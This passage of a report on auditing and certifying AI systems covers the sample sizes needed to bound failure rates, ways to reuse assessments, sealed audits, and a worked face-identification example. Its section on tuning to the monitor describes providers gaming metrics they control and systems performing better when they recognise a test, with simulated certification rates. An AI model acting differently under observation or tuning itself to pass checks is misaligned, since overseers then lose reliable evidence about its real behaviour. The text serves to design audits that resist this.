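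Showing that a failure rate is low also takes many tests. According to R-BED, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Guarantees for small groups require even more. deVadoss describes a system that fails 2% of the time overall but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users. An ordinary audit of 400 tasks would certify this system 85% of the time. An auditor drawing users at random would need about 31,200 tasks to certify it separately for that group. Testing for rare attacks also requires large samples.

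Companies could lower these costs by reusing earlier work. ETSI lets a company adapt its measurement file for similar systems and use a supplier's results for a component such as the underlying model. This would help small companies most, provided their suppliers agreed to share the results. R-BED calls for less frequent assessment when the risks are less serious. Its suggested schedule includes daily checks and a new authorisation at least every 90 days for the most serious risks, but only a monthly check and a yearly authorisation for the least serious. Srivastava, who proposed R-BED, acknowledges that nobody knows how much work keeping the records would take at scale.

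Continuous assessment could still be worth the expense for systems that learn while in use. Brecker and colleagues found that companies avoid such systems partly because each round of learning can require another full assessment, which makes static systems easier to bring to market.

### Tuning a system to its monitor

A provider that can see the monitor can adjust its system to pass the monitor's checks. ETSI's method is especially vulnerable to this because the provider chooses the metrics, builds the measurements and sees every result. Even an honest provider might focus on improving the numbers in the report and neglect everything else.

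*Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors define their own metrics and keep private test sets. Companies would promise not to store the test material or train on it without permission. Auditors could also add "canary" data, distinctive items that help them later detect whether a model was trained on the test.

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit in response. Before the system starts work, the auditor randomly chooses which of its future tasks to examine and publishes a coded record of the choice, which nobody else can read and the auditor cannot later alter. After the system has done the work, the auditor judges the chosen tasks and reveals the code. The system cannot treat these tasks differently, because they are ordinary tasks.

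In one simulation, a system had a true failure rate of 6% but failed 60% less often when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, it received a certificate in 74% of ordinary audits and 0.2% of sealed ones.

The auditor must be able to tell afterwards which answers were wrong. This could be very hard for face identification, because a manipulated image that fooled the system looks like a genuine one in the log. If one image in a thousand were manipulated, experts would have to examine about 400,000 images to find 400 manipulated ones. A laboratory would probably have to insert known manipulations into the ordinary traffic, which would again give the system a chance to recognise them.

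### The example system with a stated failure rate

Suppose a laboratory certifies the face-identification system under deVadoss's design in January 2028, with a threshold of 5%, a certification level of 2.5% and a horizon of 10,000 manipulated images. The provider knows that 12 misses in a 400-image test would exceed the limit of 11, so it pays for a test with 1,600 images. The system misses 48 of them (3%), well within the limit of 62.

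Version 2 of the test suite appears in July 2029, before the system reaches its horizon, and the unchanged system scores 88% on it. The certificate stays in force because it concerns the images that people actually submit. Newer manipulations may be much rarer among those images than in version 2, where they make up 40%. The system misses 2.9% of the older manipulations and 25.6% of the newer ones, so its overall failure rate exceeds 5% only when newer ones make up more than about 9% of the manipulated images.

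If their share rose to 20%, the system would miss about 7.5% of all manipulated images. The monitor might take a long time to detect that increase, even if somebody could identify the misses. Once the monitor raised an alarm, the certificate would end and staff would check the images by hand. The provider could retrain the system and apply again, but under the halving rule the second test would allow only 60 misses in 1,600.
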